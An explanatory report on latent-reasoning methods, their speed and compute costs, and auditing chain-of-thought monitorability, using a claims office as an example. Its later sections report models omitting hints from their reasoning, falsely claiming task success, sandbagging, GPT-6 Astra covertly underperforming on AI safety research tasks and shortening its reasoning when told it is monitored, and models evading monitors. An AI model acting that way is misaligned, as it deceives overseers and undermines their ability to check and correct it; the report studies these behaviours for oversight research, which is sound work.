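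INTACT, the 2026 method of Tire and colleagues, internalises only the start of the reasoning and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. A separate network with 107 million parameters reads the model's activations and produces 16 vectors in four groups. The network learns to give each group the same effect on the rest of the solution as the written step it replaces. A second round of training rewards the network whenever the model reaches the correct answer. At run time, the vectors follow the question, and the model writes the rest of its reasoning and the answer as text.

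On GSM8K, INTACT raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 75.8% to 79.3% and cut its output from 261 tokens to 195. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 77.6% to 79.7% and cut its output from 273 tokens to 145. The largest gain, from 72.3% to 83.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, is partly an artefact, because the original model often kept writing after giving its answer. The original model scored 78.4% in its normal chat format. Ordinary fine-tuning on full written solutions improved accuracy more than INTACT did, raising Llama-3.2-3B to 82.9%.

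This kind of partial method would shorten the 800 tokens of reasoning and leave the office some of it to read. However, it would remove the beginning, where a model might identify the type of claim and the rule that applies.

### Running the same layers again

A recurrent-depth model repeats some of its layers. Developers can train it on ordinary text, without written solutions, so the extra computation becomes part of how it predicts every token. Geiping and colleagues' design and the Ouro models, both from 2025, are examples. In some versions, as Chen and colleagues describe, the model sets the number of repetitions for each token, so that it uses less computation on easy ones. Other versions do use written solutions. RELAY, for example, trains each repetition to correspond to one step of a chain of thought.

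LOTUS, a looped method from 2026, came closest to short written reasoning in the results Tire and colleagues collected. The table compares it with earlier methods on GSM8K. The scores for CODI and LOTUS come from other papers, which may have used slightly different test conditions.

| Method | Model | Answer-only training | Internalised steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise internalisation | GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
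| Stepwise internalisation | Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |
| Coconut | GPT-2 | 16.5% | 34.1% | 42.9% |
| CODI | Llama-3.2-3B | 38.3% | 60.8% | 71.5% |
| LOTUS | Llama-3.2-3B | 38.3% | 70.0% | 71.5% |

LOTUS appears to have almost closed the gap, but the written reasoning in that row is a weak baseline because it comes from training on terse arithmetic. Llama-3.2-3B does better with no extra training, scoring 75.8% when it reasons in its own words. With LOTUS, the office would lose about six points of accuracy relative to the original model, or 13 points relative to the same model fine-tuned on full solutions. Results also vary between models. On Qwen2.5-3B, LOTUS scored 66.7%, compared with 74.8% for the terse written steps.

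### Why the training goes wrong

A model can get the right answers without learning the steps. Chen and colleagues warn that latent reasoning makes it hard to tell whether a model is reasoning or exploiting correlations between questions and answers. ProsQA may be open to such shortcuts, since a model trained only on answers scored 76.7%, almost the same as one that wrote out its reasoning. In the claims office, if most large claims in the past lacked a required document, a model that learned from decisions alone might refuse all large claims. It would look accurate until a large claim arrived with the required document. The office can check for this by testing pairs of claims that differ only in whether that document is included.

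Tire and colleagues ran a similar check on INTACT. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B the vectors for a different question, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 70.9%, so the vectors carry information about the problem. But in another experiment, with Llama-3.2-3B, they trained a single set of 16 vectors to use for every question. This set did almost as well as INTACT on mathematics (70.9% against 71.1%) but much worse on science (64.6% against 73.6%). Some of the benefit on mathematics may therefore come from a general effect, like that of a well-worded instruction, and have little to do with internal steps.

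Training can also be unstable. Deng and colleagues ran stepwise internalisation twice on nine-digit multiplication, changing only the random seed, and one run learned the task while the other failed. In another experiment, on seven-digit numbers, deleting 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight made training fail. Each deletion abruptly changes what the model should write, while the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, still relies on estimates from the old target. The researchers therefore reset the optimiser after every deletion and occasionally deleted extra tokens early to make the change between stages less abrupt. Deleting the working from the end instead of the beginning was much less successful, possibly because the last steps depend on all the others and leave few positions for the computation.

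Vector methods can also be slow to train. When a transformer trains on written reasoning, the whole text is available in advance, so one pass can process every token in parallel. With Coconut, the model must compute each vector before it can start the next, so training with n vectors takes n + 1 passes. Caching avoids repeated work, but the passes must still run in sequence. Recurrent depth largely avoids this delay because each repetition processes all the tokens together, though every repetition adds computation.

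Coconut also needed written solutions at the start of training. When Hao and colleagues skipped the gradual stages and trained it directly on questions and answers, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly below a model trained to give only answers, without vectors. The office would therefore need a supply of good written reasoning before it could train a model to work without it.

What a model internalises may not transfer to new types of problem. Deng and colleagues trained and tested each multiplication model on numbers of a single length, so the 99% on nine-digit numbers does not show that the same model can multiply eight-digit ones. Tire and colleagues tested transfer on three other sets of arithmetic problems. The original Llama-3.2-3B averaged 66.5% on them, compared with 62.1% after CODI training and 63.9% after LOTUS training. Fine-tuning on terse written steps also lowered the average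 to 62.1%, so the narrow training data probably caused more of the drop than the vectors or loops did.

INTACT did better, averaging 68.8% on the same problems. In a wider test, a version trained on mathematics, science and code improved the original model's scores on all 12 benchmarks, including some on common-sense questions, which its training data didn't cover. Leaving the model's own weights unchanged may have helped to preserve its other abilities. But each add-on network works with only one language model, so the office would have to train another if it changed models.

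### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The Information's report on GPT-6 Astra made recurrent depth a public issue. OpenAI has not published the design, and Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still referred to "architecture rumors" several days after the model's release. OpenAI's most informative statement is still Pachocki's claim that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

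Astral Codex Ten explains the claim by counting each repeat as an extra layer, so a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times has a depth of eight. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's layer count, but if it were 120, as the essay guesses, Pachocki's limit for Astra would be 240. An ordinary, non-recurrent model with 240 layers would have the same serial depth before each token.

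Open-ended hidden reasoning would have no such limit. The model would keep passing vectors to itself until it had finished the problem, whether that took 200 layers or 200,000. With written reasoning, a 240-layer model that writes 800 tokens can do up to 192,000 layers of computation in sequence, but it has to write a token after every 240. Looping a few times lets the model do more computation between tokens, but a problem that needs thousands of dependent steps would still leave intermediate results in the text. The comparison holds only if Pachocki's figure is right, and outsiders can't check it without knowing the depth of either model.

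Looped layers can't fully replace new ones, because they reuse the same weights and so add no room for new knowledge. They also use computation on every token, which leaves less for writing more tokens. According to Astral Codex Ten, developers can't just loop a model's layers until it solves the problem, because they don't yet know how to train a model to reason that way. Models learn written reasoning partly from the many examples in human text, and there is no similar supply of examples of reasoning in vectors. Coconut's failure without written solutions fits this explanation.

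A developer can double the depth of a looped model by doubling the number of repetitions, whereas doubling the depth of an ordinary model means adding layers and training many more weights. The looped model may still need more training to make use of the extra repetitions. Pachocki's statement covers Astra's current depth, but a successor with the same number of parameters could be much deeper.

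## Measuring time and computing cost

Moving reasoning inside a model saves time only if the extra internal work takes less time than the writing it replaces. It may save much less computation than time, or the reverse, because computation and time depend on different parts of the job. In the claims office, for example, Design A uses most of its computation to read the rulebook but spends most of its time writing.

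### A formula for the time per decision

The latency of a decision is roughly

$$T = \frac{n_{\text{in}}}{r} + n_{\text{out}}\,t + \sum_i w_i.$$

Reading time is the number of input tokens, n_in, divided by the reading speed, r. Writing time is the number of tokens the model writes, n_out, multiplied by the time per token, t. Total time is reading time plus writing time plus the wait, w, for each call to a search engine, calculator or other tool. A busy service adds queueing time to this total.

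A language model reads quickly because each layer processes all the input tokens at once, but it writes only one token at a time. *SweetSpot* (2026), a study of energy use in language models, points out that writing often takes most of the total time when outputs are long.

Memory traffic usually limits the writing speed. To produce a token, the chip must load the model's weights from memory, along with data it has stored about earlier tokens. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the minimum time per token as

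$$t_{\min} = \frac{W+K}{B},$$

where W is the size of the weights in bytes, K is the size of the stored data, and B is the number of bytes the chip can load per second. At two bytes per parameter, the office's 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes. A chip that loads 3 terabytes a second, a little below the rate of Nvidia's widely used H100, needs 20 milliseconds (ms) for the weights alone. It can therefore write at most 50 tokens a second for a single claim.

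The arithmetic takes far less time. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter per token, or 60 billion operations for this model. At an assumed 400 trillion operations a second, that takes 0.15 ms, so the processor spends over 99% of the 20 ms waiting for data. Reading uses the chip much more efficiently because each weight, once loaded, is used for thousands of tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that writing takes one or two operations per byte loaded, while reading comes close to the chip's arithmetic limit. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that the Qwen3 models need roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation for writing as for reading.

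### Caching, batching and speculative decoding

The key-value cache (KV cache) stores the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. A service can also keep the cache between requests. If every prompt begins with the same 6,000 tokens of rules, the model can process them once and reuse the result for every claim. This works only for text that is identical from the start of the prompt, so the model can reuse less if the search software picks different rules for each claim.

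Batching means processing several requests together, so that each weight the chip loads serves all of them. In *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025), researchers at ByteDance timed a small model at 4.8 ms per token with four requests in the batch and 10.9 ms with 64. Each request took more than twice as long, but the chip produced about seven times as many tokens in the same time. Very large batches can use up the chip's spare arithmetic capacity, though *SPAD* (2025) notes that cache size and latency limits can make this rare.

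In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. It can do this because it processes existing text in parallel, as it does when reading a prompt. It keeps the tokens before the first one that fails, replaces that one and discards the rest. If the office's model accepted an average of three tokens per pass, Design A's writing time would fall to about a third, plus the time for drafting. Total computation would rise, because the system also runs the small model and discards some of the drafted tokens.

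### The two designs in the claims office

At 50 tokens a second, writing takes 16.4 seconds in Design A and 0.4 in Design B. Reading adds about one second in A and less than 0.1 in B, if the chip performs 400 trillion operations a second. If the search for rules in A takes another 0.2 seconds, the totals are about 17.6 seconds for A and 0.5 for B.

Design A processes 7,320 tokens per claim, which takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Design B processes 520 tokens, which takes about 3.1 × 10¹³, so A uses about 14 times as much computation. The rule of thumb behind these estimates leaves out the operations used for attention, which grow with the length of the text, so it somewhat understates A's computation. It also leaves out training, which matters more for B.

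| Design | Tokens processed per claim | Operations | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,320 | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ | 16.4 s |
| A with the rulebook cached | 1,320 | 7.9 × 10¹³ | 16.4 s |
| Rules in the prompt, decision only | 6,520 | 3.9 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4 s |
| Rules in the prompt and cached, decision only | 520 | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 0.4 s |
| B | 520 | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 0.4 s |

Caching the rulebook cuts the ratio between A and B from 14 to about 2.5 but does not reduce the writing time. Reading accounts for 89% of A's computation but only about 6% of its time, so an office that wants faster decisions has to reduce the writing.

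The fourth design takes almost as little computation and time as Design B, and the office doesn't have to train any rules into the weights. It takes slightly more than B because the model still has to load and attend to the cached rules. A weekly rule change adds little computation, since processing all 6,000 tokens again takes fewer operations than one uncached claim in Design A. The fourth design works only if the model can decide claims accurately without written steps, which the test that forbids written reasoning would check.

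Commercial prices also reflect the difference between reading input and writing output. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists standard prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with separate rates for cached text.

### What latent steps and extra loops cost

A latent step produces no text, but it still takes a pass through the model. Coconut needs each vector to compute the next, so six vectors take about as long as six written tokens. It is faster than written reasoning only because it takes fewer steps.

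Tire and colleagues measured the time added by INTACT, their method for replacing the start of the reasoning with 16 vectors. Producing the vectors took 127.5 ms, about as long as writing eight tokens. The longer context also raised the time per written token from 16.03 to 16.67 ms. The model then wrote 25% fewer tokens, so the average time per maths problem still fell by 19%, from 4,180 to 3,386 ms.

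Extra loops make every token slower. In an ordinary looped model, each loop has to wait for the previous one, so R loops multiply both latency and KV cache by R, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026). In the ByteDance measurements, a second loop roughly doubled the time per token, from 4.8 to 9.4 ms, and doubled the cache, from 280 to 560 megabytes, while the average benchmark score rose from 34.7 to 39.7.

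ByteDance's parallel design recovers nearly all of that time. In a single pass, the model runs the first loop for the newest token and the second loop for the token before it. The second loop reuses most of the first loop's cache. This version took 4.9 ms per token and used 284 megabytes of memory, with the same average score of 39.7. The computation still doubles, but the chip does the extra arithmetic when it would otherwise be waiting for memory. Adding more loops may not help, since *InfuseLoop* (2026) cites earlier work in which the gains shrank or reversed beyond two loops.

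Loops slow a model more when the prompt is long, because reading already uses most of the processor's arithmetic capacity. *FlashLoop* (Yang and Liu, 2026) reports that Ouro-2.6B, a looped model, took 27 seconds to read a 32,000-token prompt with four loops, while Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model with three times as many parameters, took three seconds. Ouro's cache was 48 gibibytes and Llama's was 4. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take only about 1.3 times the work of one pass through eight billion, so attention over the long prompt and less efficient software probably account for much of the remaining gap in time. Yang and Liu's technique, which skips updates that barely change between loops, made looped models up to 1.64 times faster and cut their cache by up to a factor of six.

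If Design B needed a model that ran all its layers twice in sequence, its writing time would double to 0.8 seconds and its computation to 6.2 × 10¹³ operations. Design B would still be much faster than Design A, but Design A with a cached rulebook would need only about 1.3 times as much computation as Design B.

### Speed-ups with accuracy taken into account

Methods claimed to be much faster are often less accurate. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on the same chip. In their own method, Thinking States, a small added network writes short thoughts while the model is still reading the question, then feeds them back into the model as vectors. The table shows their results on GSM8K, a grade-school maths benchmark, and on questions that require combining two facts.

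| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K speed | Two-fact accuracy | Two-fact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 60.5% | 1× | 54.8% | 1× |
| Thinking States | 42.2% | 2.66× | 54.9% | 1.19× |
| Coconut | 32.7% | 3.14× | 33.7% | 1.14× |
| Stepwise internalisation | 34.0% | 5.71× | 28.8% | 1.59× |
| Answer only | 34.1% | 5.59× | 33.5% | 1.89× |

The only speed-up at equal accuracy was 19%, on the two-fact questions. Little time could be saved on these, since even answering with no reasoning was less than twice as fast. On GSM8K, every method that ran more than twice as fast lost at least 18 percentage points of accuracy.

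Newer methods have come closer to matching written reasoning. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) introduces FLaRe, which produces all its latent vectors together by gradually refining random noise. On GSM8K, FLaRe ran 3.9 times as fast as written reasoning with 97% of the accuracy. In the same comparison, CODI ran twice as fast with 94% of the accuracy, and Coconut ran 2.6 times as fast with 61%. INTACT's saving was smaller, at 19%, but its accuracy improved.

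A recommender system saved almost as much time as FLaRe. According to the *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), replacing about 2,840 tokens of written reasoning per sample with 10 latent tokens cut the time to process 1,000 samples by 71%. The system's developers judged the recommendations comparable. Recommending products may need fewer dependent steps than deciding claims, so the result may not carry over to the office.

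Counting tokens or forward passes can exaggerate how much time hidden reasoning saves. *TAC-CoT* (2026) describes a method that combines hidden reasoning with tool calls. On question-answering tasks, the method needed 5.5 times fewer passes than written reasoning but was only 2.4 times as fast, partly because the tool calls took as long as before. The speed-up also varies with the task and the model. *LatentChem* (2026) found speed-ups of 3.9 to 10.1 times for different kinds of chemistry problem. *LoRi* (2026), which uses five latent steps, found a speed-up of 6.9 times for a one-billion-parameter model but 5.1 times for models of three and eight billion.

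### Reasoning for longer than necessary

Shortening the written reasoning can also save time while still leaving the office something to read. Several studies suggest that much of the reasoning can be cut.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought short at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each. They then found the earliest point where accuracy peaked. Across six models and four groups of benchmarks, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the figure was 78.8%. Accuracy at the end of the reasoning was on average nine points below the peak.

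These figures probably overstate what an office could save. Picking the best of many noisy measurements makes the peak look higher than it is. Guan and colleagues' measure also counts all the reasoning as surplus if the model never gets the question right. A model also can't detect when it has reached the peak, and the timing of the peak varied a great deal between attempts at the same question. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses a simpler test and finds that 41% to 52% of the tokens come after the model settles on its final answer.

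The right length of reasoning depends on how hard the problem is. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the best budget on MATH-500 ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest. The right length also depends on the model. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on eye-chart symbols. Switching Grok from fast to thinking mode raised its accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6% and its median time from 8 to 85 seconds. GPT scored 97.0% in 70 seconds in fast mode, but 93.3% in 104 seconds in thinking mode. The researchers timed the trials by stopwatch, so the times include some operator handling.

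If half of Design A's 800 reasoning tokens were unnecessary, removing them would cut the writing time from 16.4 to 8.4 seconds. The office could test this by allowing fewer reasoning tokens for one-rule claims than for five-rule claims and checking whether accuracy drops.

### When a tool call is faster than reasoning

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and would need 200 tokens to work out a filing deadline, but only 40 to ask a date calculator for it. If the calculator replies in 0.1 seconds, using the tool takes 0.9 seconds in total, while working out the deadline in writing takes four.

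The gap is widest when a problem has many exact steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested 12 models on puzzles about rearranging items through a series of swaps. A search program solves these in under 0.1 seconds. On the longer puzzles, the models reasoned for seconds and got 17% to 42% right on their own, compared with 76% to 94% when they could use the program. The remaining errors occurred when the models passed the problem to the program or copied its answer. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, so current models may do better without the program.

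Running tools often takes only a small part of the total time. *ETA* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3 on multi-turn tasks in which tools ran for only 4.1% of the total time. The system guessed the model's next tool call and ran it while the model was still reasoning. Even if this hid all the waiting, the whole job would be only 1.04 times as fast. The model spent 38.9% of the time writing reasoning after the tool's result was already available.

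Using a tool can increase or decrease the number of tokens a model writes. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), 30-billion-parameter models often wrote fewer tokens with a code tool, while four-billion-parameter models wrote up to 35% more because they needed several calls. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), 13 of 14 models finished chains of tool calls faster, typically in about half the time, when they wrote one program to make all the calls. The exception, GPT-5, took 2.8 times as long because it wrote much more reasoning.

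### OpenAI's figures for computer use

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which models complete tasks by operating a computer. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, takes about 75 minutes. Astra was also more accurate, scoring 72.6% against Sol's 65.7%.

This time saving shouldn't be credited to recurrent depth, even if Astra has it. In a simple looped design, more loops would make each token slower, so the saving would have to come from fewer tokens, fewer actions or faster hardware. OpenAI says Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps, but better training could produce that too. The times also come from what OpenAI calls "latency simulations", and OpenAI doesn't break them down into reading, writing and waiting for the computer.

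Changes outside the model can have effects of a similar size. OpenAI reports that tasks on another benchmark, Mind2Web, finish 1.9 times as fast with Astra, but this figure also includes the effect of an update to Codex, the software that runs the model. OpenAI also sells a fast mode that runs the same model at up to twice the speed for twice the price. Isolating the effect of the architecture would require comparing two models that have the same training data, software and hardware and differ only in their loops. ByteDance came close to this with its much smaller models.

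### How to compare designs fairly

The office should compare the designs at the same accuracy by varying how much reasoning each one may write, then timing the settings that get the same share of past claims right. It should run the test at its normal load, because batching changes the result. Design A would need 19 days of writing for each day's 100,000 claims, so it would have to work on about 19 claims at a time to keep up. Design B would need only about 11 hours.

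An average can hide very slow cases. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) timed models that either made tool calls one by one or wrote programs to make them. For Gemma-4-26B, switching to programs raised the median time from 5.8 to 6.6 seconds, but the 90th percentile, the time that one task in 10 exceeds, rose from 21.0 to 33.9 seconds. One Gemma run lasted 683 seconds. For Qwen3.8-27B, switching to programs cut the 90th percentile from 15.6 to 5.9 seconds. With only 39 tasks, each 90th percentile depends on about four slow runs, so the office would need a much larger sample.

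Total time should also include retries. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) found that the average time models spent on a Python tool ranged from 5.5 seconds for GPT-4o to 52.9 seconds for DeepSeek-R1. Much of the difference came from debugging and rerunning code, which timing only the final run would miss.

The same goes for work that a design passes on to people. If a clerk takes five minutes over each decision that fails a check, every extra percentage point of failures adds three seconds to the average time per claim. Design B's 17-second advantage would disappear if it sent the clerk about six more claims per 100 than Design A.

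## Auditing written reasoning, notes and tool records

Design A takes 17 seconds longer per claim, but it leaves an auditor the rules the model received, its written reasoning and a log of the searches. The rules and the search log are strong evidence because ordinary software recorded them. The reasoning is weaker evidence because a model can leave out whatever decided the claim. Researchers can measure how often that happens in several ways, and OpenAI's tests suggest that its latest models leave out more than earlier ones.

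### Four ways a record can fail

A record is legible if its reader can understand it, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation behind the answer. It is monitorable if the person or program checking it can detect a given property of the decision, such as whether a rule was ignored. It is complete if it includes everything an auditor needs to reconstruct the decision. A record can lack any one of these properties and still have the other three.

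| Property | A case where only this property fails |
|---|---|
| Legibility | The reasoning is in French. The clerk can't read it, but the checking software can. |
| Faithfulness | The model doesn't write out an obvious subtraction of two dates. Anyone checking the claim can do it too. |
| Monitorability | The reasoning accurately reports that the model applied rule 7. The checking software doesn't know that rule 12 overrides rule 7, so it misses the error. |
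| Completeness | The office kept the reasoning but overwrote the old rulebook. A year later, nobody can tell what rule 7 required. |

*Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's main paper on monitorability, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, stresses that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, faithful reasoning in French doesn't help a monitor that can't read French. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), also by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is not fully faithful, but any monitor that knows the times table can follow it. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability, and treats faithfulness as important only where it affects what a monitor can detect.

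*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (ICLR 2026) distinguishes two ways a monitor can fail. It may be unable to extract the information in the text, or it may not make the best judgement from that information. A more capable monitor might solve the first problem, while clearer instructions might be enough to solve the second.

### Planting a hint

To measure faithfulness, researchers need evidence of how a model reached its answer other than the model's own account. One way to get it is to add a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models solved examples in which the correct option was always A. The models chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations did not mention the pattern.

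Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often justified these answers falsely in their reasoning and left out the hint.

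These percentages may understate how useful written reasoning is. Exame also describes work by Zaman and Srivastava showing that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

Suppose a clerk's note on a claim reads "probably late". The note may lead the model to check the deadline first. If the claim is late, the model's written reasoning gives a valid ground for refusal without mentioning the note. An auditor can use that reasoning to check whether the refusal was correct, but not to find out whether clerks' notes influence decisions.

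### Cutting or altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, changed the reasoning instead of the question. They cut it short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then let the model answer. An answer that stays the same without the second half of the reasoning probably didn't depend on that half. They found that answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

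To run such a test on a claim that arrived on day 12 of a 30-day limit, the office could change "day 12" to "day 42" in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. A refusal would indicate that the model uses what it has written. An approval would be harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may have reread the claim and corrected the mistake. Cutting the text is similarly ambiguous, because an unchanged answer may mean that the model had already worked out the result in the part that remains, or that it never needed the text.

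### OpenAI's monitorability tests

The suite OpenAI published in December 2025 has 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each one, the researchers have independent evidence of what the model did, and a second model, the monitor, tries to detect it from the record.

Intervention evaluations extend the hint test to more realistic cases. In one, a model predicts a diagnosis from a patient's data, with or without the patient's own opinion of what is wrong. Process evaluations use maths and physics problems for which experts have listed the known routes to the answer, so a model that answers correctly almost certainly took one of them. In outcome-property evaluations, evaluators can infer the behaviour from the result. For example, if a model passes the tests on an impossible programming task, it must have subverted them.

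The score, called g-mean², is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that flags every case scores zero.

Suppose the office's model ignored a relevant rule in 100 of 1,000 claims. The monitor flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.80 and its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.95, so its g-mean², the product of the two, is 0.76. If another model makes the same mistake in only 100 of 10,000 claims and the monitor is just as accurate, g-mean² is still 0.76. F1, a common measure that combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are correct, would fall from 0.71 to 0.24 because false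 alarms would rise from 45 to 495. Guan and colleagues chose g-mean² to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

To plan staffing, however, the office needs to know the number of false alarms. If the mistake affected 100 of its 100,000 daily claims, this monitor would send clerks about 5,000 harmless claims a day, along with 80 of the affected ones.

Hint tests need an adjusted true positive rate (TPR) because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it refuses 25% of a set of claims, and 85% of the same claims with a misleading note added. If the note never makes a refusal less likely, it must account for at least 60 of every 85 refusals, or about 71%. A monitor that attributes at least that share of the refusals to the note gets a TPR of 1. A monitor that attributes 40% of them gets 0.40 ÷ (60/85), or about 0.57.

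This method can mislead when a hint has almost no effect. In an OpenAI evaluation for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run. According to Guan and colleagues, the model had largely stopped sandbagging by then, so chance differences between samples looked like effects of the hint. The researchers now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a hint had an effect and the rest to score the monitor. With this correction, the later part of the run contains too few valid cases to report a score.

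In the December 2025 results, a monitor that saw only the model's reasoning did much better than one that saw only its actions and final answers, but a monitor that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Scores were very low on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In that test, the model judges who is in the wrong in a personal dispute. OpenAI used only its own models as monitors, which may have helped its models in the comparison with competitors.

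### A smaller model that writes more

Longer reasoning is easier to monitor, so OpenAI tested whether a smaller model that writes more reasoning could replace a larger one. It trained a family of models using amounts of computation that varied by a factor of 100 for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, then gave each model the same further training in maths, science and coding. The researchers ran every model with different amounts of reasoning and compared those that performed equally well.

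In general, a smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computation per answer. If the larger model had used that extra computation to reason for longer, it would have performed slightly better than the smaller one. OpenAI calls the disadvantage of choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax".

If the office replaced its 30-billion-parameter model with one half the size, each token would take half the arithmetic and, for a single claim, about half the time. The smaller model could write about 1,600 tokens of reasoning in the time the larger one takes to write 800. If it needed more than that to reach the same accuracy, it would use more time and computation than the larger model. OpenAI trained each model only once and tested them on subjects close to their training, so the trade-off may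 be different for claims.

An auditor can also get more text by asking the model follow-up questions after a decision. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while the original question, reasoning and answer were still in the context window. This improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it. The office would need little extra computation if it used this method only on disputed claims, but it would have to keep the full exchange for every claim.

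### Whether an auditor can use unfaithful reasoning

A model can leave its real reason out of the text, so a record that shows no problem doesn't prove that the decision was sound. The text is still informative when the model can't do the task without it, which is the usual reply to some critics' conclusion that unfaithful reasoning is worthless to an auditor. For example, a model that has to follow 16 cross-references, and can't do so in its activations, must write down the number of each rule it reaches. An auditor can check those numbers even if the rest of the text is misleading.

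Hint tests are nearly the opposite case, because a model can copy a hint with almost no reasoning and doesn't need to write about it. Guan and colleagues found a similar weakness in an evaluation where the model can't finish its task because tools fail or information is missing. The model misbehaves if it claims success or hides the failure. A false claim of success probably needs no written reasoning, and some of the lies left no trace for the monitor to find.

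This reply applies better to intermediate results than to motives. A model may have to write down which rule it reached, but not why it preferred one reading of that rule. The reply also applies to fewer tasks as models become able to complete longer tasks without a written chain of thought.

OpenAI's investigation of covert underperformance in GPT-6 Astra shows that reasoning can be useful even when it omits the decision that matters. The researchers built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version.

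| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical concern | 0.75 |

An auditor who searched GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for an admission would have missed most of its underperformance on safety research tasks. According to the OpenAI report that Zvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, most of the sessions where staff first noticed the problem contained no obvious decision to underperform in the reasoning, and OpenAI's monitors raised no alarm. Yet runs with brief expressions of concern accounted for most of the performance gap. This doesn't prove that the concerns caused the underperformance, but it gave the researchers a pattern to investigate.

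Reading a model's reasoning can also make a monitor less accurate. In a security simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed the violation in 19% of the records when it saw only the actions, and in 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the increase. A plausible justification in the reasoning may have led the monitor to classify the action as acceptable. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

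This result conflicts with OpenAI's 2025 finding that monitors generally do best when they see everything, though the models and tasks were different. The office could run its monitor once with the reasoning and once without, and send a claim to a clerk if either run flags it. This would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

### The fall in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra

Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model, describes it as substantially less monitorable than earlier models. The Stack, a technology publication, quotes the system card's description of "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". Some of these chains of thought were empty or nearly empty. In one evaluation, Astra also wrote less when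 testers told it they were monitoring its reasoning.

Zvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring when testers instruct it to, and that OpenAI reports GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this in some tests.

OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But if the flagging system relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could come from less informative text instead of better behaviour.

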